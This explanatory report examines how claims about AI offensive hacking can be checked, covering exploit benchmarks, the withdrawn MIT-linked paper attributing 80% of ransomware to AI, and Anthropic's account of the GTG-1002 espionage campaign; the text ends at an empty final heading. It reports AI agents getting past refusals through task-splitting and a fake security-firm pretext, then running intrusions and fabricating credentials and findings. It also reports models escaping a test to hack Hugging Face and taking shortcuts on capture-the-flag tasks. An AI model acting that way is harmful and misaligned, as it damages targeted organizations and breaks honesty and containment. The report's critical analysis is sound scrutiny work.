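# AI companies' claims about offensive hacking ability and their part in arms-race arguments

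## What a claim about AI hacking asserts and how it can be checked

Hacking means making a computer do something its owner has not allowed, such as handing over files or running a stranger's program. In 2025 and 2026, AI companies, computer security firms and military contractors all published claims about how much of this work AI can do. Journalists repeat these claims and governments act on them, so it matters what each claim asserts and whether outsiders can check it.

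On 7 April 2026, Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude AI models, announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and held it back from general release. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), ranked the latest AI models above nearly every human expert at "finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". It said that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, and that the fallout as such abilities spread "could be severe". A reader can take at least four different claims from this: that AI finds flaws in software, that it builds the tools to exploit them, that it carries out a break-in from start to finish, or that it damages well-protected organizations. The announcement asserts the first two outright, presents the damage as a future risk, and hardly mentions complete break-ins.

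### From a flaw to a damaged victim

A program might ask for your name and set aside memory for 64 characters, but the programmer forgot to make it check the length. If you type 500 characters, the extra ones spill into neighboring memory, which holds other data, including the location of the next instruction to run. This mistake is called a buffer overflow. It is one kind of vulnerability, a software flaw that could let someone make the software do something it should not. A vulnerability is called a zero-day if the software's maker does not know about it and so has not fixed it.

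Finding the flaw means noticing one missing check in what may be millions of lines of code. To show that the flaw is real, the finder will usually send a very long name and watch the program crash. As Cheng, Lucas and colleagues point out in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026), such a crash shows that an outsider can reach the bug, but not whether an attacker could do any harm with it. To do harm, the attacker needs an exploit, which is working code or input that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Here, the extra characters must be exactly the ones that turn the overwritten note into a pointer to the attacker's own instructions. Modern systems deliberately make this hard, for instance by shuffling where things sit in memory so that the attacker does not know where to point. ExploitBench, a test that Cheng and colleagues used, divides the progression from triggering a bug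 to gaining full control into 16 separate abilities.

Many software flaws never lead to a working exploit. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the technical post behind Anthropic's announcement, reports that the model found flaws in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system on most servers) that an attacker could trigger remotely. After several thousand scans, the model had not managed to exploit any of these, though it did exploit others that require the attacker to have an account on the machine first. *FrontierCyber*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, adds that the faulty code may not run at all in the way customers install the product, or the attacker's input may never reach it. Conversely, Carlini and colleagues describe a flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, that someone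 reading the code might have dismissed as unexploitable. Only the attempt to exploit it showed that the expected protection did not apply.

An exploit gets the attacker into one program on one machine, which may hold nothing valuable. An intrusion is the whole attack, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as a chain that runs from scouting for targets, through exploiting a flaw, to keeping a foothold and then stealing data or destroying systems. The attacker has to find passwords, use them to reach the next machine, and keep track of it all over hours or days. In the research the report reviewed, AI systems failed at long sequences of steps. They ran irrelevant commands, lost track of where they were and did not recover from simple errors. But an intrusion doesn't always require an exploit. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington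 think tank CSIS, notes that many attackers log in with stolen or leaked passwords, so an AI that is poor at building exploits could still help an intruder.

The remaining claim is that AI can harm a defended target. A well-run company installs security fixes promptly, asks for a second proof of identity at login, monitors its network and removes intruders. One of Meta's risk thresholds is the automated compromise, from start to finish, of a corporate network that follows best practice. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which assesses one of Meta's models against that threshold, acknowledges that its tests did not measure performance in a realistic corporate environment. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world. In July, however, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said that its own models had broken out of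 a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026).

### What each kind of evidence can show

Much of the published evidence consists of scores on capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), hacking exercises in which success means retrieving a hidden string from a prepared system. Developers publish these scores in system cards, the documents in which they report a model's test results and risks at release. A CTF is easy to repeat, and the hidden string makes success easy to verify. But a CTF is also easier than a real attack. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) notes that in a CTF the target has already been chosen, a flaw certainly exists, and nobody is defending the system. Results also do not carry over well from one contest to another. Bengio and colleagues mention an AI system that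 finished in the top 3% of a high-school-level competition but solved nothing in a professional one.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025), whose subtitle advertises the world's top CTF agent, says that the agent's victories "don't guarantee equivalent real-world effectiveness". The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, treats a strong CTF score as necessary but not sufficient evidence of real-world offensive ability. An AI may also capture a flag without hacking anything. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) examined the step-by-step records of AI agents and separated the flags they won by real exploitation from those they got by shortcuts. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all test for hacking ability, but that none reports auditing the results for cheating. Scores can also understate a model's ability if its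 harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions for long tasks, is weak. The Beam report estimates that a stronger harness would raise its model's score.

A cyber range, a simulated computer network for practicing or testing multi-step attacks, comes closer to an intrusion. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests the most advanced AI models, runs a range named The Last Ones, which imitates a company's network. The attack takes 32 steps and ends with stealing data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups these steps into nine milestones. UK AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. But the attacker starts with access to the network, and UK AISI describes the networks as small and undefended. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, UK AISI therefore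 wrote that it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Results on a range also tend to improve with the amount of computing the tester uses, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing how much was used.

The strongest evidence that an AI can find flaws in real software is that the software's maintainers confirm and patch the vulnerabilities it reports, because they have then checked the claim themselves. Carlini and colleagues stress that zero-days have the further advantage that the model cannot have memorized the answer from its training data. Overflows and similar memory errors are easy to confirm because a tool can detect the stray memory access, whereas confirming that a login page lets in the wrong person takes more judgment. A count of confirmed flaws doesn't show how much the search cost, or whether last year's model would have found them for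 the same money. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, raises this doubt about the surge in reported flaws after Mythos Preview came out, since spending on such searches probably surged too.

Claims about actual attacks need different evidence. An indicator of compromise is a technical trace of an attack, such as an internet address or file fingerprint, that lets others check whether they were hit. It can confirm that an attack took place, but it is much weaker evidence that an AI took part, because an internet address looks the same whether a person or a program was using it. The company that runs the model usually holds the record of what the AI did. Victims can confirm the break-in and the damage, but often don't know what the attacker used. Bengio and colleagues warn that incident reports rarely allow confident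 attribution to AI, since any rise in attacks may have unrelated causes. A claim is easier to check when the attacker and the victim are both named, because both can be asked about it. This was true when Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's model, a case CBS News covered in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* in September 2026.

Independent replication, in which people with no stake in the result run the same test and get the same answer, is stronger evidence than any of this, but it is rare. It requires access to the model and a full description of the test. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that the design, scoring and difficulty of such evaluations should ideally be open to inspection. Some evaluations meet part of this standard. Anthropic ran its own models on ExploitBench and gave the results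 and transcripts to the benchmark's creators, who verified the scoring but did not run the models themselves. Irregular's FrontierCyber tests models against real phones, databases and services with their defenses in place, and gives every model the same objective without telling it how to get there. This answers several complaints about CTFs, but Irregular is a commercial evaluator that designs and scores the benchmark itself.

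None of these measures can be converted into another. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) treats them as complementary evidence with no common scale and warns against reading any of them as the probability of a real attack.

### Five ways a claim can fail

The following list applies to rebuttals as much as to claims.

1. The claim is false. The flaw does not exist, or no AI had a part in the attack. A small instance comes from curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data: Epoch AI relates that four of the flaws Mythos Preview reported there were false alarms.

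2. Nobody outside can check it. Carlini and colleagues could not describe most of their findings, because over 99% of the flaws had no complete fix yet and details would have helped attackers. They conceded that this made some claims "difficult to verify" and published cryptographic hashes instead, short fingerprints computed from the hidden documents. Once a document appears, anyone can confirm that it matches its fingerprint and that Anthropic has not altered it since. Whether it describes a real and serious flaw is a separate matter, and has to wait for publication. Such a claim may well be true.

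3. It is true only under easy test conditions. ExploitGym, another test of exploit-building that Cheng and colleagues report on, switches off standard security protections in its baseline version. There is nothing wrong with that as long as the condition travels with the result. UK AISI names its easy conditions beside its scores, and AISI still listed the missing defenders and alarms in later work. The failure comes when a company, or a reader, takes success on an undefended network for success against a bank.

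4. It is true but not new. Epoch AI cites a startup, AISLE, which claims that even some small, freely available models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. (Recognizing a flaw may be a good deal easier than finding it unprompted.) The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has likewise described recent gains as in line with long-term trends. Epoch AI's own verdict is split: Mythos Preview was a large advance in building exploits, and it is unclear how large an advance it was in finding flaws. "Not new" can be right about one ability and wrong about the other.

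5. It is sound in the original report and exaggerated in the retelling. CSIS writes that Mythos Preview achieved a 72.4% success rate at developing working exploits, and does not name the test. The figure appears to come from an experiment on a single component of a single browser, Firefox's JavaScript engine, with flaws that an earlier model had found and that Mozilla had since patched. Carlini and colleagues count 181 working exploits there in what they describe only as several hundred attempts; 181 out of 250 would give exactly 72.4%. The CSIS piece argues against alarm, so nobody need have meant to exaggerate. The general name for the result is threat inflation, presenting a danger as larger or more certain than the evidence shows.

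Skeptics have made the same mistake. Some argued that Mythos Preview was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but Epoch AI traced part of that argument to tests of an early version of the model. The comparison was fair for that version but wrong for the stronger one that Anthropic's partners received.

### Who makes the claims, and the arguments they enter

A developer that reports alarming hacking ability in its model also shows customers and investors how capable the product is. A security vendor sells protection against the danger it describes. CrowdStrike, for example, reported an 89% rise in attacks by AI-enabled adversaries, though CSIS notes that most of them relied on existing methods. A defense contractor gains when a government decides that it must buy AI systems before a rival does. These interests are a reason to ask for evidence but do not show that a claim is wrong.

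The offense-defense balance, an idea from the study of war and security, comes up when claims about AI hacking reach governments. It compares how much an attacker must spend to succeed with how much a defender must spend to stop the attack. AI could shift the balance in either direction, because attackers can exploit the flaws that a model finds and defenders can repair them.

In a security dilemma, one state's steps to protect itself make other states feel less safe, so they arm in turn. Hacking ability tends to create this dilemma because a rival can hardly tell whether a state searching for software flaws intends to fix them or use them.

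An arms-race narrative describes AI as a contest between rival states in which the main danger is falling behind. Anthropic uses this narrative in its announcement when it presents the new hacking abilities as "another reason why the US and its allies must maintain a decisive lead" in AI.

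## The study that tied 80% of ransomware to AI

Security researchers also use "arms race" for the contest between criminals and the companies they attack. In April 2025, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race: When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) argued that AI was putting the criminals ahead. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for unlocking them. In September several news sites repeated the 80% figure as a finding of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and by early November MIT had taken the paper down.

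### The authors and the figure

Michael Siegel directs Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, a research program at MIT's business school, and Sander Zeijlemaker is an affiliate there. The other two authors work for Safe Security, a company whose software estimates how likely a business is to be hacked. Vidit Baxi co-founded the company and runs its own security, and Sharavanan Raajah is a threat researcher.

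The title page gives all these affiliations but doesn't mention that Siegel is listed as an adviser on Safe Security's undated *Technical Advisory Board* page. The timeline in Safe Security's *About Us* lists joint research with MIT in 2018, and the World Economic Forum's *Safe Security* profile credits MIT with co-developing the product's algorithms. Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-Linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, points out that the MIT program, which calls itself a "confidential academic forum", is a consortium that companies pay to join. (Gooding writes for Socket, itself a security vendor.) One of Siegel and colleagues' recommendations to executives is to adopt AI-driven risk quantification, which Safe Security sells, and they cite the company's own blog in support. These ties don't show that the 80% figure is wrong.

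The exact figure is 80.83%, or 2,272 of 2,811 recorded incidents. In the body of the paper, Siegel and colleagues attribute these 2,272 incidents to "AI-enabled Threat Actors", but in the summary they write that "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". They also write that AI is "now automating entire attack sequences" with little human involvement. That would mean AI carrying out complete intrusions, the kind of claim that needs the most evidence. A count of incidents by group can at best support the claim that the attackers were AI-enabled, not claims about what AI did in the attacks.

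### How the count works

Siegel and colleagues do not name the source of their incident data or define "AI-enabled", which they use interchangeably with "AI-powered", "AI-driven" and "AI-associated". Their method has to be inferred from the numbers. They apparently labeled eight ransomware groups as AI users, then counted every incident by those groups. Each group on their list has one footnote.

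| Group | Incidents | Source cited for the group |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | US government advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | US government advisory |
| Akira | 314 | Web page on experts' warnings that Akira would launch AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
| BlackBasta | 189 | US government advisory |
| ALPHV/BlackCat | 155 | US government advisory |
| Cactus | 93 | Security vendor's post on how it stopped a Cactus infection |
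| DragonForce | 84 | Security vendor's page on an attack against one company |
| FunkSec | 74 | Security vendor's report on FunkSec as an AI-powered group |

(One of the paper's tables swaps the counts for BlackBasta and ALPHV. The total is the same either way.)

The four advisories come from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, and according to Gooding none of them mentions AI. The groups they cover account for 1,707 of the 2,272 incidents, so if Gooding is right, three quarters of the attacks counted as AI-driven rest on sources that don't mention AI. The source for Akira is a prediction about 2025, but the incidents date from 2024. Only the FunkSec report has a title stating that the group already uses AI, and FunkSec accounts for less than 3% of the incidents.

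The total of 2,811 incidents also seems to cover only ten ransomware groups rather than all ransomware, and only 2024 rather than the "2023-2024" given in the text. A later table lists the ten groups' incidents by year, and the 2024 figures add up to exactly 2,811. The 539 incidents that supposedly did not involve AI users belong to two of the groups, Play and Medusa, but the table's heading calls all ten "AI associated", which would make the share 100%. The share of all ransomware would presumably be lower than 80%, but the paper doesn't contain the data to calculate it.

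Because the method labels whole groups, it also can't detect changes in how much criminals use AI. In 2023 the same eight groups had 2,262 of the ten groups' 2,751 incidents, or 82%, a slightly higher share than in 2024. Criminals probably didn't use AI less in 2024 than in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT came out, so the percentage more likely reflects how active each group was.

Elsewhere in the paper, the label seems to be based on how the software behaves. Siegel and colleagues present REvil as AI-powered because the group set its ransom demands by what each victim could afford, and Conti because it sought out backups before locking files. They write that LockBit's software uses AI models to decide when to attack, often at night or on weekends, though a person could choose those times without AI. They also describe WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading programs from 2017,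 as AI-powered.

A statistic about phishing, the use of fake messages to trick people into giving up passwords, has the same problem. The paper says that AI-generated phishing emails have increased by over 1,000% since 2022. Its source is a press release by the vendor SlashNext, which announces in its headline a 1,265% rise in phishing emails since ChatGPT's launch but does not say that AI wrote them.

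### An example with invented numbers

In a hypothetical example, three gangs carry out 1,000 ransomware attacks in a year: 600 by gang A, 250 by gang B and 150 by gang C. One member of gang A asks a chatbot to correct the English in a ransom note, which the gang uses in five attacks. The gangs don't use AI for anything else.

The number of "AI-driven" attacks depends on what the term means. If it means that AI carried out the attack, there were none. If it means that AI helped in any way, there were five, or 0.5%. If it means that the gang behind the attack has used AI, all 600 of gang A's attacks count, or 60%.

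The percentage also depends on which gangs are in the database. If gang C is missing, gang A's 600 attacks are out of 850, and the share rises from 60% to 71%. If gang C is included but a member of gang B tries the chatbot once the following year, the share rises from 60% to 85%, even though the gangs attack just as often and in the same way as before.

Such labels are even less informative because many ransomware groups rent their software to outsiders who do the break-ins. One renter's use of a chatbot reveals little about the others.

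### How the figure spread

Before he cited the 80% figure, Stuart Madnick, the program's founding director, had already described AI in cybersecurity as an arms race that attackers were winning, according to MIT Horizon's *AI and Cybersecurity*, a January 2025 interview. On 21 May, he told a members-only conference that 80% of ransomware attacks were now AI-driven. Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *AI and Cybersecurity*, a summary of the event, introduces his statement with "Not surprisingly". Baxi spoke the same day on a panel that Siegel moderated.

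The number reached a wider public through MIT Sloan's website. Church's article about the paper, *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, originally had the headline "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence". That headline survives in Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*, a digest of a report by the technology news site The Register. In the first version of the article, which survives as a repost, Church also promised readers a list of the top 10 "AI-generated ransomware threat actors". The paper contains no such list, and the phrase literally means that AI created the attackers.

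On 11 September, Çelebi's (2025) *MIT Sloan*, an article for the news site Dataconomy, put the figure in its headline. The same day, Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, said that AI had powered 80.83% of the attacks and that the statistic "isn't theoretical". Later that month, Rosenquist (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Used in 80% of Ransomware Attacks*, wrote that adversaries "used AI 80.8% of the time in their attacks". TechRadar's *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI* inverted the figure, as if someone had examined the remaining fifth, which consisted of attacks by the Play and Medusa groups, and found it free of AI.

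All of these versions describe attacks, although the count is of groups, and most leave out the careful phrase "attributed to threat actors utilizing AI." The stronger claim is in the paper's subtitle and on its first page of text, so the journalists did not invent it.

### The objections

In late October Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors ransomware groups, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" on the social network Mastodon. As Gooding reports, Beaumont objected that REvil did not use AI to set its ransom demands, that CISA had never said it did, and that the gang was active before the boom in generative AI. Beaumont also complained that the paper treated Emotet, a malicious program that had been gone for years, as AI-driven. (The authors' actual phrase for Emotet is "AI-like features", although they list it as an example of AI-powered ransomware.)

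Marcus Hutchins, who tracked many of the named groups professionally, wrote on LinkedIn that the study seemed to count any group known to use AI "for anything in any capacity". The study never explained how it established that a group used AI at all. Hutchins added that several of the groups had died out before 2023, the start of the period the study claimed to cover.

That last objection is correct about the paper but does not affect the 80.83% figure. The paper's examples of what AI-powered ransomware can do include long-gone names such as REvil, Conti and Emotet, but none of them is among the eight groups in the count. The count fails for the other reason Hutchins gives, which is the lack of evidence about those eight groups.

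Both critics went further and said that groups they monitored did not use AI. This is harder to establish, because someone who watches a gang's servers and takes apart its software could easily miss one member polishing emails with a chatbot. Their experience does count against the claim that AI runs whole attacks, because such attacks would probably leave more evidence. Other practitioners reported the same experience, including Steve Handy, who manages investigations of break-ins and commented that he had not seen "a single AI ransomware event".

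Some of this argument was about a different study, a CrowdStrike-sponsored survey in which 38% of 1,100 security leaders named AI-enabled ransomware as their top concern. The threat analyst Harlan Carvey replied that such surveys measure what security leaders fear, not what happens in incidents.

Beaumont attributed real ransomware cases to stolen login details and missing multi-factor authentication. Larger reports broadly agree. Gooding cites Verizon's 2025 review of data breaches, which found that stolen credentials and software vulnerabilities were the main ways in, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which described AI as an incremental aid to criminals. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a vendor's survey of victims, also ranks compromised identities first. AI may still play a part, because a criminal can steal a password with an email that a chatbot wrote, but these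 findings make it hard to believe that AI was already driving four attacks in five.

The critics called the figure false, which is slightly stronger than the evidence supports. They are very probably right about the claim that AI "drives" 80% of attacks. But nobody has shown what share of attacks come from groups in which somebody has used AI for something. That share might even be high, but it would be a poor measure of the danger.

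### The withdrawal and what remained online

MIT Sloan replaced the paper with a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025), which was much more skeptical than the site's earlier piece. TechRadar also quoted an answer from Google's AI search assistant that the figure was "not supported by current data". That answer is poor evidence, since such an assistant mostly summarizes what others have published.

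Siegel replied that the authors were working as fast as possible on a new version. He said the paper had three main points: ransomware attackers are using AI more and more, "we should find a way to measure it", and companies can already prepare. These points are much more modest than the published paper's claims. If researchers still need to find a way to measure AI use, they can't already have measured it at 80.83%. The paper's own counts don't show an increase either, as the comparison with 2023 makes clear. In the remarks that TechRadar quotes, Siegel did not say how the authors had classified the groups.

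The university also gave its article a more neutral title, as Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* noted. Church's revised text keeps Siegel's advice to companies but drops the statistic. In an editor's note, MIT says it removed references to a working paper "that is being updated following recent reviews". The note does not mention the 80% figure or any problem with it. It was unchanged in May 2026, half a year after the withdrawal.

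Other sites never changed their stories. On 22 July 2026 the investment magazine Mugglehead still carried its story under the original headline, *Eight out of 10 latest ransomware attacks are AI-powered, MIT says*. The MIT program kept the arms-race framing, though not the number. Madnick spoke on the "Escalating Agentic AI Arms Race" at its members' conference in June 2026, according to the schedule in Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Cybersecurity and the Next Wave of AI Systems* (2026).

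## Anthropic's report of an AI-run spying campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which describes how a group the company calls GTG-1002 used Claude to spy on companies and government agencies. Anthropic could base its account on a record of what the AI did because the attackers used the company's own model. The MIT paper contained no such record for any attack. Anthropic wrote that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Outsiders can't check either claim from what the company has published.

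### The campaign

The group used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write programs and run commands on a computer. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days tracing it, banning accounts and notifying victims. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic reported "a handful" of successful intrusions. The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) reported up to four and said the hackers stole sensitive information in some of them.

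The attackers had built a program that divided each attack into small jobs and handed them to several copies of Claude. Each job looked harmless by itself, and the attackers pretended to work for a security firm that was testing defenses. Claude then explored the targets' networks, found and exploited vulnerabilities, collected passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to a spy. It also kept notes that another team could use to take over. According to Anthropic's report, Claude took part in every stage of an intrusion after the target was chosen.

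People chose the targets and had to approve the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords to get further into a network, and the final selection of data to steal. In a shorter public post with the same title, Anthropic estimated "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" per hacking campaign. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, told the Journal that the hackers attacked "literally with the click of a button". He was more careful in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, saying that Claude did not move from listing a target's systems to testing them until a person had reviewed the list, and that the operation was "not fully automatic".

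Anthropic acknowledges in the report that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". Claude claimed to have passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery, so the attackers had to check everything it told them. The public post is milder, omitting "frequently" and saying that Claude "occasionally hallucinated credentials". Neither version gives the number of errors.

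These errors are also relevant to Anthropic's own evidence, because the company reconstructed the campaign largely from the activity of a model that exaggerated its successes, and it used Claude "extensively" to analyze the data. Anthropic says it validated the successful intrusions but does not explain how.

### The corrected speed

Anthropic originally wrote in its public post that Claude had made "thousands of requests per second". On 14 November, a day after publication, it corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", which agrees with the full report. The corrected rate is hundreds of times lower. SC Media's column *Anthropic’s AI disclosure*, published in the first 24 hours, relied on the wrong figure when it asked how the hackers paid for so many requests and how they initially avoided detection. Both things are much easier to explain at a few requests per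 second.

Anthropic also says in its report that the attack's speed "proves" the use of an autonomous model rather than a person working interactively with one. At several requests per second, nobody was reading each answer before the next request went out. But the speed doesn't show how much Claude was deciding, because the framework could have sent many of the requests in an order that its human builders had fixed in advance. According to the report, the framework's logic kept track of the attack and moved it from one phase to the next.

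### A share of what?

The 80 to 90% figure has several versions. Two are from Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities and testified to Congress under oath on 17 December 2025. The transcript is the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

| Source | What Claude did 80 to 90% of |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, full report | "tactical operations", with people contributing 10 to 20% of "total effort" |
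| Anthropic, public post | "the campaign" |
| The Wall Street Journal, citing Klein | the attack |
| Graham, speaking to the committee | the work that previously required humans |
| Graham, in writing | the campaign's tasks |

If the figure were a share of time, it should match the two examples in the report that give durations. In one, Claude works for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude works for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. Pairing low figures with low and high with high puts Claude's share of the time at about 95 to 97%, more than Anthropic claims.

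Claude's share would also be higher if measured by actions. Six human decisions for each of 30 targets would total 180, compared with thousands of requests to Claude at the peak alone. But Claude's share is close to zero if we count only the decisions that people reserved for themselves, such as whom to attack and what to steal. Claude made many smaller choices, such as which stolen password to try on which system.

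Graham's written version is the clearest. It counts tasks, and the remaining 10 to 20% are tasks in which people directed Claude or reviewed its output. The result still depends on how finely someone divides the work, because scanning a hundred machines can count as one task or a hundred. Anthropic says it based the estimate on the operation's tempo, request volume and activity patterns, but it hasn't published a list of tasks or a method for counting them.

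The estimate also seems to leave out the work of building the framework, which Klein called the hardest part of the system and "human intensive". Suppose, with invented numbers, that people spent 300 hours building it, and that each of 30 targets then took ten hours of Claude's time and half an hour of a person's. Claude's share of the total time would be 95% excluding the building work and 49% including it. If the group used the same framework against 300 targets, the second figure would rise to 87%. How much the building work matters therefore depends on how often the attackers can reuse the framework, and Anthropic shut down this group's accounts within weeks.

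In his spoken version, Graham claimed instead that Claude replaced 80 to 90% of the human labor. He and Klein both estimated that the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten, though Graham called this estimate preliminary. The estimate requires a comparison with a human team, which nobody has made. Hours that Claude spent on passwords it had made up would count as work in Anthropic's logs, but a human team would not have needed those hours.

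Academics disagreed about Anthropic's claim that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tasks. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor, doubted the figure because the phases of a complex attack are hard to link without human checks. She saw "a hybrid model" in which people supervised the critical decisions. Anthropic also describes such supervision, and it is compatible with Claude doing 80 to 90% of the tasks. The public post's stronger wording, "executed without substantial human intervention", is harder to defend, since people could stop each attack at several points and had to correct what Claude told them.

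### Missing indicators

Kevin Beaumont, who also criticized the MIT paper, objected that the report contains no indicators of compromise and nothing else that defenders could act on. He was right about the indicators. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, contrasts the report with the detailed indicators that CISA and its foreign counterparts had recently included in a report on Chinese state spying. The Stack quotes a security specialist known as djnn, who also complained that Anthropic's report does not name the attackers' tools or explain how to recognize an AI agent in a network.

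The security firm Volexity had already published such details in October 2025, when it released indicators with its report on a different China-linked group that it believed was using AI. Volexity had to infer the AI's involvement from signs such as the campaign's tempo and "nonsensical decisions". Anthropic could observe the AI directly, but outsiders would need some of Anthropic's logs, not just indicators, to check how much of the work Claude did. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but asked for material of this kind, including prompts, code samples and failures.

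Klein replied that Anthropic had given indicators to technology firms, research labs and others it has sharing agreements with, but did not want to release them to the public. Graham repeated under oath that partners, including other leading AI developers, had received them. Some outsiders may therefore have been able to check parts of the account, although none appears to have said publicly what it received or found.

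The Debrief suggests that publishing detailed logs and victims' names could help copycats and complicate law enforcement. Victims may also want to finish their own investigations before commenting. These are good reasons to withhold names and prompts, but they apply less to internet addresses and file fingerprints, which don't show anyone how to repeat the attack. Publishing those would, however, tell the attackers which of their servers defenders know about. Anthropic does not object to publishing such indicators in every case, since it included them for later cases in its September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

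### The link to the Chinese state

Anthropic expressed "high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored but did not explain why, as the security news site The Record noted. Klein later explained that the group's infrastructure and behavior overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that its targets matched what China's Ministry of State Security would want. The hackers also kept office hours, took weekends off and appeared to stop work during a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was further evidence that he could not share.

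The working hours suggest at most where the hackers were, and a careful group could fake them. The choice of targets fits a spy agency, but might also fit a private group that sells secrets. The overlap in infrastructure is probably the strongest of these reasons, but it's the hardest for outsiders to assess, because Anthropic has not published the infrastructure or named the earlier groups. This reason also depends on earlier investigators having identified those groups correctly.

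Some critics found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose maker could watch them. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, would have expected them to build a tool in-house, and suggested that they wanted the publicity as a message to Washington. A simpler explanation is that Claude was better at the job than what they had. No published evidence supports either explanation, and the choice of an American model is by itself weak evidence against the attribution.

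A Chinese embassy spokesperson called the attribution "unfounded speculation" in Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*, though China would presumably deny the attack whether or not it was responsible. According to the same article, no independent agency had confirmed the attribution.

Anthropic's more recent wording is weaker. The September 2026 report refers to "a suspected state-sponsored campaign", but it uses "suspected" for state groups in general, so the change may just be house style. It also gives reasons for attributing another campaign to Russia, including agreement with public reporting on a known group. The November report gave no comparable reasons for its attribution of GTG-1002.

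### Ordinary tools and few successes

*Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (Ars Technica, 2025) quotes Beaumont as saying, "The threat actors aren't inventing something new here." Anthropic agrees, reporting that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source security-testing tools, and Graham testified that the campaign produced no fundamentally new techniques. The use of ordinary tools does not count against Anthropic's claim, which was that an AI had operated them. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and NYU, found the attacks "trivial" but was alarmed that AI had largely run them.

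The more serious objection is that ordinary automation might have done as well. State hackers have used scripts for years, and Easterly pointed out that nobody outside knew which tasks AI had sped up. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* mentions Hexstrike, a package that lets AI agents operate more than 150 security tools but still requires a lot of human expertise. Measuring what Claude added would require comparing the campaign with one that used the same tools and conventional scripts, which Anthropic did not do.

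Dan Tentler, the founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted Anthropic's account as a whole. He asked why models would give attackers what they want "90% of the time" when everyone else has to put up with flattery, refusals and hallucinations. Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90% is the share of the work done by the AI, not a success rate. Anthropic also said that the attackers had trouble with hallucinations and got around refusals by deceiving the model. Tentler's comparison with legitimate users is still a reasonable ground for doubt, since many skilled professionals reported only modest gains from the same tools. However, CyberScoop mentions that NYU researchers had already built a similar framework that automated large parts of a ransomware attack, so the general design was feasible.

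Only four of the 30 attempts succeeded, a rate of 13%, and Ars Technica asked whether human hackers might have done better. Nobody knows how often the same group succeeds against such targets without AI. Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack and interrupted it, so some attempts may have failed only because the attackers had lost their accounts. A low success rate may also be acceptable to a spy agency that needs only a few good sources, if AI lets one operator do the work of ten.

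The success rate counts against the report's broader claim that less experienced groups can "now potentially" carry out attacks on this scale. GTG-1002 was well resourced and had developed a framework that Klein considered difficult to build, yet most of its attempts failed.

### Marketing and regulation

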